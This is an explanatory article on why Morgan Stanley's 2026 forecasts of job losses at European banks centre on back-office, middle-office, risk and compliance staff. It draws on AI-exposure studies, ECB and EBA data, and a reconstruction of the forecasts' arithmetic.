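# Why Morgan Stanley's 2026 forecast of European bank job losses falls on back-office, middle-office, risk and compliance staff

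## The forecast and the parts of a bank it names

Morgan Stanley, a US investment bank, has analysts who advise investors on the shares of other banks. At the end of 2025 they forecast that 35 European lenders could cut about one job in ten by 2030. Those lenders together employ about 2.12 million people, so a 10% cut would be about 212,000 jobs. The analysts thought cuts were most likely in "central services", which support the business without dealing with customers: back office, middle office, risk management and compliance.

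Morgan Stanley has not made the note public. Outsiders know about it from a Financial Times article, which is also available in The Irish Times as *AI is forecast to ‘put 200,000 European banking jobs at risk’*. PYMNTS' *AI Could Help Eliminate 200K EU Banking Jobs By 2030* dates the Financial Times article to 31 December 2025. Later coverage mostly dates the forecast to January 2026, and "the January forecast" is the more convenient name.

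The Financial Times named two causes, AI and branch closures, but did not divide the 212,000 job losses between them. Branch staff deal with customers, so most jobs lost when a branch closes are outside central services. The 212,000 therefore covers more than jobs lost to AI and more than central-services jobs, although people often quote it as a count of one or the other.

Morgan Stanley also wrote that many banks had quoted efficiency gains "to the tune of 30 per cent" from AI and further digitalisation. That figure comes from the banks themselves. In the same article, Jason Napier, head of European banks research at UBS, said that banks "aren't delivering improved efficiency yet".

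### One loan, from application to repayment

A business loan passes through all of these functions, so following one shows what each does. Suppose a packaging manufacturer wants to borrow €2 million over five years to buy a machine. The details vary from bank to bank, but the loan takes roughly the following route.

The firm first meets a relationship manager, who asks what the machine is for, collects a few years of accounts and proposes a loan amount, term and interest rate. Relationship managers, branch staff, financial advisers and traders all belong to the **front office**, the staff who deal with customers or bring in revenue.

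Before the bank can lend to a firm, an analyst has to look the firm up in the company register, work out which people ultimately own it and compare their names with sanctions lists. Bankers call these checks KYC, for "know your customer". They fall under **compliance**, the function that makes sure the bank obeys the law and its own rules. Compliance officers write the policy and decide the hard cases. The analysts who do the routine checks may report to them or work in an operations department.

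Meanwhile a credit analyst uses a rating model to estimate from the firm's accounts how likely it is to default, and writes a paper on whether it can afford the debt. A credit officer in **risk management** then approves the loan, refuses it or asks for better terms, such as a claim on the machine if the firm stops paying. Risk managers also measure how much the bank could lose and set limits on it. The credit officer does not answer to the relationship manager, who may have a sales target. Supervisors require compliance and internal audit to be independent in the same way, and bankers call these two and risk management the control functions.

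After the approval, staff in the **middle office** check, value and control what the front office has agreed, before the bank settles it. They compare the signed contract with the approved terms and make sure that the insurance and the claim on the machine are in place. If the firm also buys an interest-rate swap, which turns its floating interest rate into a fixed one, someone in the middle office who is independent of the trader who sold it also has to confirm the swap's terms and keep recalculating its value.

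The **back office** moves the money and keeps the records. Its staff set up the loan in the bank's systems, pay out the €2 million, collect the instalments and investigate any payment that differs from the amount due.

Over the five years of the loan, risk managers review the firm's accounts and lower its rating if sales fall. Compliance analysts repeat the KYC checks and investigate when software flags an odd payment on the firm's account. These investigations are part of anti-money laundering (AML), the wider duty to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. When the last instalment arrives, the back office releases the claim on the machine and archives the file. The firm may have met only the relationship manager among the people who worked on its loan.

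Banks' organisation charts don't always follow these definitions. Call-centre staff are front office by the definition above because they talk to customers, yet many banks run their call centres from the same department as payments. Credit analysts work beside the relationship managers in some banks and in risk management in others. German supervisory rules require a unit independent of sales to cast a second vote on most business loans. German banks call that unit *Marktfolge*, usually translated as "back office", although a British bank would count many of its staff as risk management.

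Software developers are even harder to place. When Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts in October 2026, its executives told investors that 60% would fall on "support functions" because the bank needed fewer developers, as Cameron (2026) reported in *AI is coming for bankers*. In *Why a global bank is slashing thousands of jobs* (2026), MarketWatch described the same cuts as part of the bank's reliance on AI for back-office tasks, which would make most readers think of payment clerks. "Support functions" is a broader term than "central services", since banks often use it to cover developers, human resources and finance. The Financial Times did not list any of these among the central services, but its wording did not rule them out.

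Other banks use different labels. eFinancialCareers' *Morgan Stanley thinks European banks are full of old staff*, an article on a later Morgan Stanley note, reports that UniCredit places half of its employees in the "back office", that Standard Chartered is cutting "central functions" and that Morgan Stanley estimates cuts to "central services" at HSBC. A back office that makes up half of a bank's staff almost certainly includes people whom another bank would class as middle office, risk or technology. A 20% cut to the back office can therefore mean different job losses at different banks.

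### The cost-to-income ratio

Morgan Stanley's analysts presented AI as a chance for banks to improve their cost-to-income ratio when earlier rounds of cost-cutting were yielding few further savings. The ratio is operating costs divided by operating income, so a lower ratio means a more efficient bank. A bank that takes in €100 from interest, fees and trading, and spends €60 on salaries, buildings and computers, has a ratio of 60%. If it cuts its costs by 5%, to €57, the ratio falls to 57%. It could also reach 57% without cutting any jobs if costs stayed at €60 and income rose to about €105. Operating costs don't include losses on bad loans, so a bank with a low ratio can still lose money.

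The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks of the euro area, publishes their cost-to-income ratio every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, the 109 banks in the ECB's *Supervisory Banking Statistics for significant institutions* (2026) had operating income of €166.5 billion and costs of €91.0 billion, a ratio of 54.6%. The ratio was 54.9% a year earlier. Costs rose by about 2.3% over the year, and the ratio improved only because income rose slightly faster. The list of banks also changed a little.

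The Financial Times singled out France and Germany as countries where the ratio remains high. The ECB put it at 65.8% for French banks and 58.0% for German ones, against 47.1% in Italy and 43.2% in Spain. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that monitors risks across the sector, sorts ratios into three bands, which puts France in the worst (above 60%) and Germany in the middle (50% to 60%). The EBA's *Risk Dashboard Q1 2026* (2026), which also covers countries outside the euro area, ranks France's ratio third-highest and Germany's seventh. France is the stronger example of a high ratio, since German banks were only about three points above the euro-area figure by the spring of 2026.

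Investors care about the ratio because European banks earn less than American ones. The ECB's banks made an annualised return on assets of 0.69% in the first quarter of 2026, while the FDIC (2026), the US deposit insurer, reported 1.26% for the banks it insures. The comparison is rough because the American figure covers 4,278 institutions of all sizes and the European one only large banks. European banks also trade at lower prices relative to their book value, the net worth in their accounts. The consultancy zeb (2026) found that, among the world's 100 largest banks, American ones traded at 1.72 times book value at the end of that quarter and Western European ones at 1.19 times. BNP Paribas, the large French bank, traded below book value, at 0.78 times.

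A bank's chief executive has little control over interest rates or economic growth, which drive much of its income, so cost cuts are easier to promise. Christian Sewing of Deutsche Bank gave investors two key metrics for the first quarter of 2026, a return on equity and a cost-to-income ratio of just under 59%, according to MarketBeat's *Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) attributes the higher profits that banks forecast to an expected decline in staff and other administrative expenses. It says this may be "a rather optimistic assumption", because technology spending, which is one of those expenses, may well keep growing.

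### The May 2026 note

Morgan Stanley returned to the subject in May 2026 with a note by Giulia Miotto and colleagues, which Bloomberg reported. Using a productivity gain of 30%, meaning more work done per employee, they estimated that banks could cut 10% to 20% of jobs over five years and save 4% to 9% of their costs. For French banks as a group, that saving would lower the cost-to-income ratio from 65.8% to between 63.2% and 59.9% if income stayed the same. (This calculation is based on ECB figures and does not come from the note.) Even a 9% saving would leave their ratio far above that of Spanish banks today.

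The analysts expected much of the reduction to come from people leaving voluntarily. eFinancialCareers reports that 27% of European banks' staff are over 50 and only 15% are under 30, and that nearly 20% of staff at French banks are over 55. Morgan Stanley wrote that this older group could leave "through natural attrition alone", meaning that they retire or resign and the bank does not replace them, and called the result an "execution-free cost opportunity". The potential savings are large because staff accounted for 61% of the banks' costs in 2025, up from 57% in 2018.

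"Execution-free" seems too strong. An employee who was 51 when the note came out will be 56 five years later, which is below normal retirement age across most of Europe. Some of the over-50s will resign or retire early, but a bank that wants most of them gone within five years will have to persuade them to leave, usually with money. A bank that relies on attrition also can't choose who leaves, so it may lose staff from a branch network or a credit team it wanted to keep.

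Morgan Stanley raised its forecast in May from a central estimate of 10% to a range that starts at 10%, and only the upper end of that range is double the January figure. Several outlets reported that the whole forecast had doubled, including The Next Web in *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast* and Yellow in *AI Threatens 400,000 European Banking Jobs, Morgan Stanley Says*, which both put the new figure at roughly 400,000 jobs, up from 200,000. That figure is presumably the top of the range, 20%, applied to January's 2.12 million employees, which gives 424,000. The middle of the range would be about 318,000. Both calculations assume that the May range applies to the same 35 banks.

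The Next Web also wrote that the January forecast had concentrated the losses in KYC and AML work, among other areas. The Financial Times article mentions compliance but not KYC or AML specifically. Morgan Stanley's analysts may well have had those checks in mind, but the published account of the January note does not show it.

### A different 200,000

An estimate from a year earlier has nearly the same headline number. On 9 January 2025, Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, forecast that banks worldwide would cut as many as 200,000 jobs within three to five years (the date comes from Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Job Losses May Top 200,000 as AI Replaces Roles*, 2025). Its analyst Tomasz Noetzel also thought the back office, middle office and operations were most at risk. The two forecasts are easy to confuse, especially because Bloomberg also reported on Morgan Stanley's May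 note.

According to Fortune's *Wall Street job losses may top 200,000 as AI replaces roles* (2025), Bloomberg Intelligence used a different method, surveying chief information and technology officers at banks including Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. On average, the 93 respondents expected a net cut of 3% of their workforce, and nearly a quarter expected between 5% and 10%. Noetzel listed customer service separately from the back and middle office, saying it "could see changes". Noetzel also said that AI would transform the workforce rather than fully eliminate jobs.

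Published coverage has mostly distinguished the two estimates, though sometimes only barely. In June 2026 the Chinese finance site 金融界, in *彭博：未来3-5年全球银行业或裁20万人，后台岗位最危险* (2026), reported Bloomberg's estimate of 200,000 job losses at banks worldwide and, in the next sentence, Morgan Stanley's estimate of 200,000 at 35 European banks. The site labelled both correctly but presented the Bloomberg estimate as a forecast for the coming three to five years when it was already 17 months old.

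Anyone who merges the two forecasts will misjudge how large a share of jobs Morgan Stanley expected banks to cut. If 200,000 jobs are 3% of the workforce, the survey's average, then the surveyed banks employ between six and seven million people. Morgan Stanley expected about the same number of losses from a workforce less than a third that size, so the percentage cut in its January forecast was more than three times what the technology chiefs had predicted for their own banks a year before.

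## Why the forecast puts the cuts in central services

Press coverage of the two Morgan Stanley notes gives the conclusions in more detail than the reasoning. Some pieces of the argument did reach the press, and the rest is fairly easy to reconstruct. It probably runs like this:

- Central services employ a large share of a bank's staff.
- Their work is mostly reading, comparing and recording documents and data, which AI does well.
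- They earn no revenue, so a bank can cut them without obviously losing sales.
- Banks hired many control staff after the financial crisis and the money-laundering scandals, and may now have more than they need.
- Many employees are near retirement, so banks can shrink without dismissing many people.

The point about retirement comes from the May note. eFinancialCareers' account of that note also says back-office staff don't directly generate revenue and have jobs susceptible to AI, though that may be the journalist's wording rather than the analysts'. The point about past hiring is a reconstruction, included because at least one bank's chief executive has made it in private.

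### The share of staff in central services

Banks don't publish headcounts for "central services". Morgan Stanley cited UniCredit, which counts half its employees as back office, but one bank's classification is weak evidence about the 35 banks in the forecast.

The EBA's pay surveys allow a rough estimate for the whole sector. For each area of a bank, the EBA reports the number of "identified staff", whose decisions can materially change the bank's risk, and the percentage of the area's employees that they make up. Dividing the number by the percentage gives the area's total headcount. In the EBA's *Benchmarking of remuneration practices at the European Union level* (2022), for example, control functions had 5,382 identified staff in 2020. They made up 5.20% of everyone working there, which implies about 104,000 control staff. The same calculation for every area gives this breakdown of 131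 banking groups:

| Area | Employees in 2020 (calculated) | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Retail banking | 1,305,000 | 63.5% |
| Corporate functions | 367,000 | 17.9% |
| All other | 127,000 | 6.2% |
| Investment banking | 115,000 | 5.6% |
| Independent control functions | 104,000 | 5.0% |
| Asset management | 30,000 | 1.5% |
| Boards | 7,000 | 0.3% |

The staff in these areas add up to almost exactly the 2.05 million employees the EBA reports, so the method seems sound. Corporate functions, control functions and "all other" together make up 29% of staff, well short of half. Many back-office employees are probably in the retail row, because a clerk who processes mortgages for the retail division can count as retail staff. UniCredit's half could therefore be typical, but the EBA's data don't show whether it is.

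The estimate is more informative about risk management and compliance. If Morgan Stanley's 35 banks have the same mix of staff, they employ about 107,000 people in control functions, including internal audit. Even if the banks eliminated every one of those jobs, they would reach only half of the 212,000 in the January forecast. Most of the cuts in central services therefore have to come from the back and middle office, however well AI does compliance work. (The estimate may leave out KYC analysts who work in operations departments.)

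### How well AI does the work

Economists call an occupation "exposed" to AI if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. Most exposure studies start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In a widely used method from 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues assessed whether a large language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality.

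In March 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared those ratings with what people use Claude for at work. By the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 90% of the tasks in office and administrative jobs. Actual use was much lower in most occupations, but not in data entry. Anthropic counted a task as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related use. It gave the task full weight if Claude did it automatically and half weight if Claude assisted a person, then averaged over the time workers spend on each task. Coverage was 67% for data entry keyers, whose main task is to read source documents and enter the data. Financial analysts were also among the most exposed.

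Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, asked instead how easily AI developers could train a model to do each task through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores. This works best when a computer can simulate the task cheaply and check the result. A language model rated 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations. Tasks that need a human body got zero. The language model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, including how easy the output is to verify and how much cases differ, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 100.

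Data entry keyers had the highest score, 76.1. Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks came eighth with 70.5, which is equivalent to an average rating of about 7.3 out of 10 and doesn't mean that AI can do 70% of the job. Office and administrative occupations averaged 53.2. Business and financial occupations, where the US classification puts compliance officers and credit analysts, averaged 50.4, against 7.6 for construction. So the case is stronger for clerks who check and record than for people who decide. Across all tasks, the ratings were lowest for verification and for variety of cases. An unusual ownership structure in a KYC file is difficult on both counts, because few other files resemble it and it is hard to confirm that the analyst got it right.

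Other studies mostly agree that office work is exposed to AI, but they disagree about which kinds. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review that compares several indices, finds credit analysts, loan interviewers, new accounts clerks and brokerage clerks in lists of the most exposed occupations. It also finds astronomers and physicists in such lists. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) scores data entry keyers systematically lower than Eloundou and colleagues did. It puts observed exposure for financial and investment analysts at 57%, while theoretical estimates range from 46% to 77%.

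Some of this disagreement comes from using language models as raters. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite an experiment in which three leading models applied the 2023 method to the same tasks and agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the models. Their own index was much more stable, with correlations of about 0.97 between raters. Even so, it's safer to rely on the broad ordering of occupations than on any single score.

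Central services don't stand out in that ordering, which is a problem for the forecast. Computer programmers came first in Anthropic's ranking, with 75% coverage, and customer service representatives came second. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also found higher scores for computing jobs than for clerical ones. In Britain, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) places clerical workers in a group at the 65th percentile of exposure, slightly below senior managers and professionals at the 69th. A bank's developers and call-centre staff are at least as exposed as its payment clerks, but neither group belongs to the four functions that the January forecast named. AI's ability to do the work is therefore a reason to expect cuts in much of the bank, and the argument needs its other premises to explain why they would concentrate in central services.

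### Why exposure is not job loss

If a KYC analyst spends 60% of the week on tasks that AI can do in half the time, AI frees up 30% of the analyst's week, minus the time spent checking its output. The bank could then employ fewer analysts, or it could use the time to clear its backlog or review risky customers more often, in which case the productivity gain would eliminate no jobs.

How a job's tasks fit together also matters. Anthropic cites work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb on jobs in which one badly done task spoils the rest. Employment in such jobs may not fall until AI has reached every task. If AI takes over 60% of one analyst's work, the bank still needs someone to do the rest, and it may not be able to give those tasks to a colleague if they need the same knowledge of the file. A bank with 100 analysts has more room to reorganise.

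Cost is another obstacle, because building a training environment is a fixed expense that pays off only for tasks people perform on a large scale, and low wages weaken the case further. A large bank therefore has more reason to automate payment queries, which it handles in great numbers, than a rare type of swap. A software company that sells the same tool to many banks can spread the cost across them. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say their index does not predict net employment.

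*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, also calls the step from technical exposure to actual use "far from mechanical". Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) sorted occupations into four levels of exposure in *Generative AI and Jobs*, a study for the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. They used Polish task data, a survey of workers and expert reviews. Clerical jobs were among the most exposed, according to a summary by Párraga Pérez (2025) on an EU website. About 25% of workers worldwide, and 34% in high-income countries, had some exposure, but only 3.3% worldwide were in the highest group. Gmyrek and colleagues thought AI was more likely to transform jobs than eliminate them, because most occupations still include tasks that need a person.

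That judgement is from May 2025, and the ratings behind Anthropic's 90% reflect what models could do in early 2023. Models have improved a great deal since then, so both may understate what AI can now do in an office. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how people use generative AI in practice, already suggested that AI may perform tasks itself, rather than assist the person doing them, more often in financial operations than in most other fields.

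Anthropic's study found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed American workers since late 2022, and it could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. The hiring figure is more relevant to European banks, because a bank that shrinks by not replacing people who retire hires fewer graduates without adding anyone to the unemployment count.

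There is also reason for caution about this kind of forecast. Anthropic notes that a well-known estimate put about a quarter of US jobs at risk of offshoring, but that most of those jobs had healthy employment growth over the following decade.

### Staff who earn no revenue

Other parts of the bank are just as exposed to AI, but the forecast concentrates on central services probably mainly because cutting jobs there is less likely to reduce income. If a bank dismisses a relationship manager, some customers may follow that manager to a competitor, which would reduce income within a year or so. Income should stay the same when software takes over a payments clerk's work, so the clerk's job is safer to cut for an executive who has promised investors a lower cost-to-income ratio.

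The reasoning is strongest for clerical processing and weaker for functions whose mistakes take years to surface. The packaging manufacturer from the loan example can't draw its €2 million until someone has finished the KYC checks and approved the credit, so a bank that cuts those teams before the software is ready will lend more slowly and may lose the customer. If it approves loans less carefully instead, the damage will appear later as bad debt. The cost-to-income ratio excludes loan losses, so it would improve at first even if the cuts turned out to be a mistake.

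Regulation also makes control staff harder to cut than back-office staff, although the forecast lists them together. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires control staff to be independent and to "have appropriate authority". It sets no minimum headcount, so a bank could argue that ten compliance officers with good software have as much authority as 20 without it. But the bank has to persuade its supervisor, whereas it can close a payments team on its own judgement, subject to labour law.

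### The growth of control staff

Deutsche Bank is the clearest example of this growth. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported on a leak of 15 million of the bank's files. Butcher, in *Sleepless nights at the top of Deutsche Bank and over-hiring control staff*, cites the newspaper's finding that the bank increased its control staff by 26% in the three years to 2022, or about 8% a year. Citi also expanded its control staff to deal with regulatory problems and has since been cutting back.

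A bank that hires thousands of people quickly to satisfy a regulator will probably end up with duplicated checks and slow manual procedures, which it may then have a chance to remove using AI. Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, made a similar complaint in a leaked 2018 email, writing that the pendulum had swung too far into "the '110 per cent control' area". He wanted fewer people and committees running investigations, with the reductions made in a way the bank could defend to regulators.

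Sewing, the chief executive, wanted fewer control staff when he wrote the email in 2018, but their number then rose by 26%, presumably because supervisors wanted more control than he did. That makes the example less encouraging for anyone expecting cuts. Deutsche Bank says that the leaked matters date back many years and that it is now a "different, stronger and safer bank". If its supervisors agree, it may have more freedom to cut than it had in 2018, though a new scandal would take that freedom away.

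Figures for the whole sector show much less growth. The same calculation used for the 2020 data, applied to the EBA's *Remuneration Benchmarking and High Earners Report 2014* (2016), shows control staff rising from 3.3% of all employees in 2013 to 4.6% in 2014, or from about 95,000 people to 129,000. Most of that rise probably comes from banks reclassifying existing staff. Banks had only begun to report control functions separately with the 2013 data, and between the two years the "all other" category shrank by about 90,000 people while control and corporate functions together grew by about 96,000.

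The share rose only from 4.6% in 2014 to 5.0% in 2020, and the two figures aren't fully comparable because the earlier sample includes British banks and the later one doesn't. (The calculation gives 5.8% for 2019, but that figure is unreliable because the staff counted in each area that year add up to 14% more than the EBA's total.) The data start too late to show what happened straight after the financial crisis, but they suggest that hiring on Deutsche Bank's scale was typical of banks in regulatory trouble, such as the Dutch lenders that built up large anti-money-laundering teams, and not of European banks in general.

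Even if every bank had grown its control staff by 26% and now reversed the whole increase, the cuts would account for only a tenth of the job losses in the January forecast. They would remove 21% of the estimated 107,000 control staff, or about 22,000 jobs.

### Employees near retirement

With 27% of staff over 50, a cut of about 10% looks feasible. If the over-50s are spread evenly between 50 and 65 and everyone retires at 65, a third of them, or 9% of all staff, would retire within five years. This is a reconstruction, and the true figure depends on how many people in their early sixties still work at banks. Resignations at any age would add to this. To reach 20%, a bank would need many more people to resign or retire early and would have to leave nearly all their posts empty.

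Individual banks differ widely from the average. eFinancialCareers reports that 60% of staff at Banco BPM in Italy are 50 or older, while 22% of staff at UBS are in their 50s. Banco BPM could cut its workforce substantially through retirement alone, but UBS would soon have to pay people to leave.

The published figures give ages by bank and by country but not by function, and they include retail staff, so they don't show whether the people about to retire work in the departments where AI saves labour. Suppose a bank has 10,000 employees, half of them in central services, with the same mix of ages in every department. If 1,000 people retire over five years, 500 will leave central services and 500 will leave branches, advisory teams and trading desks. Taking the whole reduction in central services would hardly be "execution-free", because the bank would have to retrain 500 clerks and analysts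 for front-office jobs, or hire 500 new people for those jobs and dismiss 500 from central services.

Age therefore explains how banks could cut jobs better than it explains which departments would lose them. Works councils and collective agreements in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain make rapid dismissals difficult, as The Next Web points out, so without an ageing workforce the same productivity gain would lead to slower or more expensive cuts.

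Retirement also removes experience. Conor Hillery, who helps run JPMorgan Chase in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, warned in the Financial Times article about the January forecast that bankers could lose their understanding of the basics in the rush to adopt AI. JPMorgan was trying to use AI for basic functions while still training junior staff in core tasks such as building cash flow models. Hillery was talking about bankers, but the same problem could arise in a payments department where the people who know how the old systems fail are close to retirement and the bank has stopped hiring young staff.

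### From a 30% productivity gain to jobs and costs

Press reports give Morgan Stanley's 30% productivity gain and its estimate of 10% to 20% fewer jobs, but not the steps between them. The steps below are a reconstruction.

If each employee does 30% more work, the same amount of work needs 1/1.3 of the staff, or 77%. The cut is 23%, and it applies only to people whose work AI speeds up. The January note refers to "efficiency gains" of 30%, which could also mean that the work takes 30% less time. In that case, the cut would be 30%.

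| Share of staff whose work AI speeds up | Job cut if output per person rises 30% | Job cut if the work takes 30% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (corporate, control and other staff in the EBA data) | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| 50% (UniCredit's back office) | 11.5% | 15% |
| 100% | 23.1% | 30% |

The 10% cut forecast in January is close to what the calculation gives for a bank where half the staff work in central services. If AI raises output per person by 30%, it would have to reach 43% of employees for a 10% cut and 87% for a 20% cut, the top of the May range. A bank where AI speeds up the work of 87% of employees is also using it in branches, call centres and trading. So either the 20% figure includes cuts far beyond central services, or Morgan Stanley expected a larger productivity gain within them. If the whole 20% came from half the workforce, that half would have to shrink by 40%, which takes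 a productivity gain of 67%.

These figures hold only if the amount of work stays the same and banks achieve the 30% gain. If work grew by 2% a year for five years, a 30% gain would reduce staff in the affected departments by 15% instead of 23%. A bank with half its staff in those departments would then reduce its total by 7.5%. UBS's Jason Napier attributed the lack of results so far to banks not having fully implemented the tools. The Next Web notes that nobody has shown across the sector that banks can turn productivity gains into job cuts at the rate assumed in the May forecast.

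Staff account for 61% of the banks' costs, so cutting 10% of staff at average pay would save 6.1% of costs, and cutting 20% would save 12.2%. Morgan Stanley forecast savings of 4% to 9%. If the 4% goes with the 10% cut and the 9% with the 20% cut, its forecast savings are only about two-thirds to three-quarters of what cuts at average pay would save.

One possible reason is that the people who leave earn less than average. In the EBA's 2020 data, the 2% of employees classed as identified staff received 9% of all pay, and everyone else earned about 7% less than the overall average. If no identified staff left, a 10% job cut would save 5.6% of costs instead of 6.1%. For the saving to fall to 4%, the leavers would have to earn about a third less than average, or roughly €40,000 a year at 2020 pay levels. That is plausible for payment clerks but less so for risk managers, or for employees over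 50, who tend to earn more than younger colleagues in the same job.

Spending on technology could account for the rest. The Next Web describes the change Morgan Stanley expects as a "structural recomposition", in which data engineers, AI-platform operators and model-risk specialists replace traditional compliance officers and back-office processors. The new staff would probably cost more per person than those they replace, and the banks would also have to pay for software. If extra technology spending made up the whole difference between 6.1% and 4%, it would equal 2.1% of costs. The banks in the ECB's statistics spent €91.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so that would be about €1.9 billion a quarter.

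eFinancialCareers' account of the note points away from that explanation, since it says the savings would allow banks to spend more on technology. This suggests that the 4% to 9% is what banks save before the extra spending. If so, lower pay has to explain most of the difference, and the analysts were probably assuming that the jobs would go mainly among clerks and processors and much less among well-paid risk and compliance specialists.

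## What counts as automation, and how far European banks have gone

How many jobs a bank can cut depends on how much of the work its software takes over. Banks use the words "AI" and "automation" for four different kinds of tool: fixed-rule software, machine-learning models, generative AI and AI agents. The ownership check on the packaging manufacturer from the loan example shows what each does.

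### Four ways to check who owns a company

Suppose a holding company owns 60% of the manufacturer, and the founder owns half of the holding company. The founder then indirectly owns 30% of the manufacturer. EU rules generally require a bank to identify anyone who owns more than 25% of a firm, so the KYC analyst has to trace the ownership back to the founder.

Fixed-rule software, which bankers often call robotic process automation, follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. It can take the manufacturer's registration number from the loan application, enter it in the company register, download the ownership documents and copy the shareholders' names into the bank's sanctions-screening system. If the register changes its layout, the software may stop or copy the wrong field. It also finds only the holding company unless the programmer included a step to look up the next firm in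 the chain. An analyst still has to read the documents and work out who ultimately owns the holding company.

The bank might train a machine-learning model on several years of past KYC files, using facts such as the countries involved, the number of companies in the chain and how recently the owners changed. The model then gives the manufacturer's file a risk score, and the bank decides which scores call for a senior analyst. The score helps the bank spend less time on low-risk files, but it doesn't identify the manufacturer's owners, and someone still does the check.

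Generative AI can read the documents themselves, including scans and foreign-language texts. It can find the two shareholdings, multiply 60% by 50% and draft a note naming the founder as a 30% owner. The analyst checks the note against the documents and decides whether to accept it. Mistakes can be hard to spot because a note that overlooks a recent share transfer reads as well as a correct one.

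An AI agent is a generative model that also uses other software, so it can carry the case through several steps. It looks up the manufacturer, finds that the main shareholder is another company, looks that company up too, requests a missing document from the relationship manager, screens the founder's name and fills in the file. It may also use fixed-rule software and a scoring model. The bank decides whether the agent may close the file or only prepare it for an analyst to approve.

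An agent's errors can add up because each step relies on the ones before. For example, if an agent gets each of six steps right 98% of the time and nobody catches its mistakes, only about 89% of its files will be entirely correct. More than 1,100 of every 10,000 files would contain an error, so it matters a lot where the bank has people checking.

Scoring models and fixed-rule software are both well established in banks. Machado (2026) points out in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that the sector has decades of experience with complex models. Today's staff numbers therefore already reflect much of what these older tools save, so the cuts in the forecast would have to come mainly from generative AI and agents, or from wider use of the older tools.

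### Does a person still look at every case?

A bank can use the same generative model to automate the ownership check or to assist the analyst who does it. The check is automated if the software closes the file without an analyst; software that only helps an analyst finish each file sooner is assisting.

To tell which one a bank's announcement describes, a reader can ask whether a person still looks at every case, only at exceptions, or only at a sample. The answer makes a large difference to the number of staff the bank needs. Take a bank that checks 1,000 ownership files a month, with made-up but plausible times:

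| What analysts look at | Assumptions | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Every file, without AI | One hour each | 1,000 |
| Every file, with an AI draft | 30 minutes each | 500 |
| Exceptions only | Software closes 800 files; the 200 difficult ones take 90 minutes each | 300 |
| A sample only | Software closes every file; analysts check 10%, at 30 minutes each | 50 |

A bank that reports "50% faster reviews" is probably describing the second row, where an analyst still opens every file, while one that says AI "handles 80% of cases" is probably describing the third. In this example, having AI handle 80% of cases saves only 70% of the hours, because the remaining files are harder than average.

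Checking only exceptions works if the software can identify them correctly. If it wrongly closes a file with high confidence, no analyst sees that file. A careful bank would therefore also check a sample of the closed files. Checking a tenth of them would raise the total in this example from 300 hours to 340.

Banks often say that they keep a "human in the loop", but a bank has still automated a decision if people get involved only after it is made. The 13 banks that took part in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) described having a human in the loop as central to their processes, but they interpreted the phrase differently. In some cases the person's role in credit decisions was limited to explaining a decision to a customer who asked. In fraud detection, some banks involved people only afterwards, for instance when a customer complained.

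An announcement may also describe a pilot, in which a bank tries a tool on a limited number of cases. Staff often keep doing the work the usual way so that the bank can compare results, which means a pilot saves little labour and may even add some. Routine use begins when the bank's normal procedure relies on the tool.

Surveys often count pilots and full deployments together. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 79% of financial firms worldwide had process automation "at pilot stage or beyond", which doesn't show how many had got past the pilot. The report classes four of the five most common uses of AI as back-office functions, which fits the forecast. However, the most common internal uses also include data visualisation and software engineering, which are not part of a payments clerk's job.

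The Cambridge survey is also a reason to be careful with firms' descriptions of their own progress. It found that 53% of respondents spent under $100,000 a year on AI, yet they reported high maturity in generative AI and agents. That sum would barely pay for one experienced engineer in many European cities. Some respondents are presumably small firms, but a large bank could not replace a department on that budget.

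### Surveys of euro-area and EU banks

The ECB collects data on new technology every year from the large banks it supervises. More than 90% of these banks use AI tools and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), which cites a September 2026 speech by Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, for both figures. In February, Machado, another board member, put the share using AI in some form at more than 85%.

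These figures show that almost every large euro-area bank uses some AI, but they are weak evidence about jobs. A bank counts as a user of generative AI whether it has given its lawyers a summarising tool or automated most of its KYC checks. The ECB's percentages also can't rise much further, so they won't show future progress well.

According to Machado's rough breakdown by function, banks increasingly use generative AI in IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line applications such as customer support. Only document analysis falls clearly within central services, so actual use is spread as widely across the bank as the exposure studies suggest.

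Between May and August 2025, ECB supervisors held workshops of three to four hours with each of 13 banks from nine countries, discussing fraud detection and credit scoring, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. In credit scoring, AI mostly supported human decisions, though banks automated decisions on some small retail loans. The ECB writes that they did so "sometimes" in one passage and "often" in another. In fraud detection, models raised alerts in real time and human investigators followed them up.

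None of the 13 banks used generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, they cited development time, cost and doubts about whether they could trust it. They relied on established machine learning, mostly models built from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The ECB concluded that AI in fraud detection was "not (yet) a revolution", though banks reported lower fraud losses and fewer false positives, which are alerts about legitimate activity. Staff then have fewer alerts to investigate, so even an older kind of model can save labour without making the final decision.

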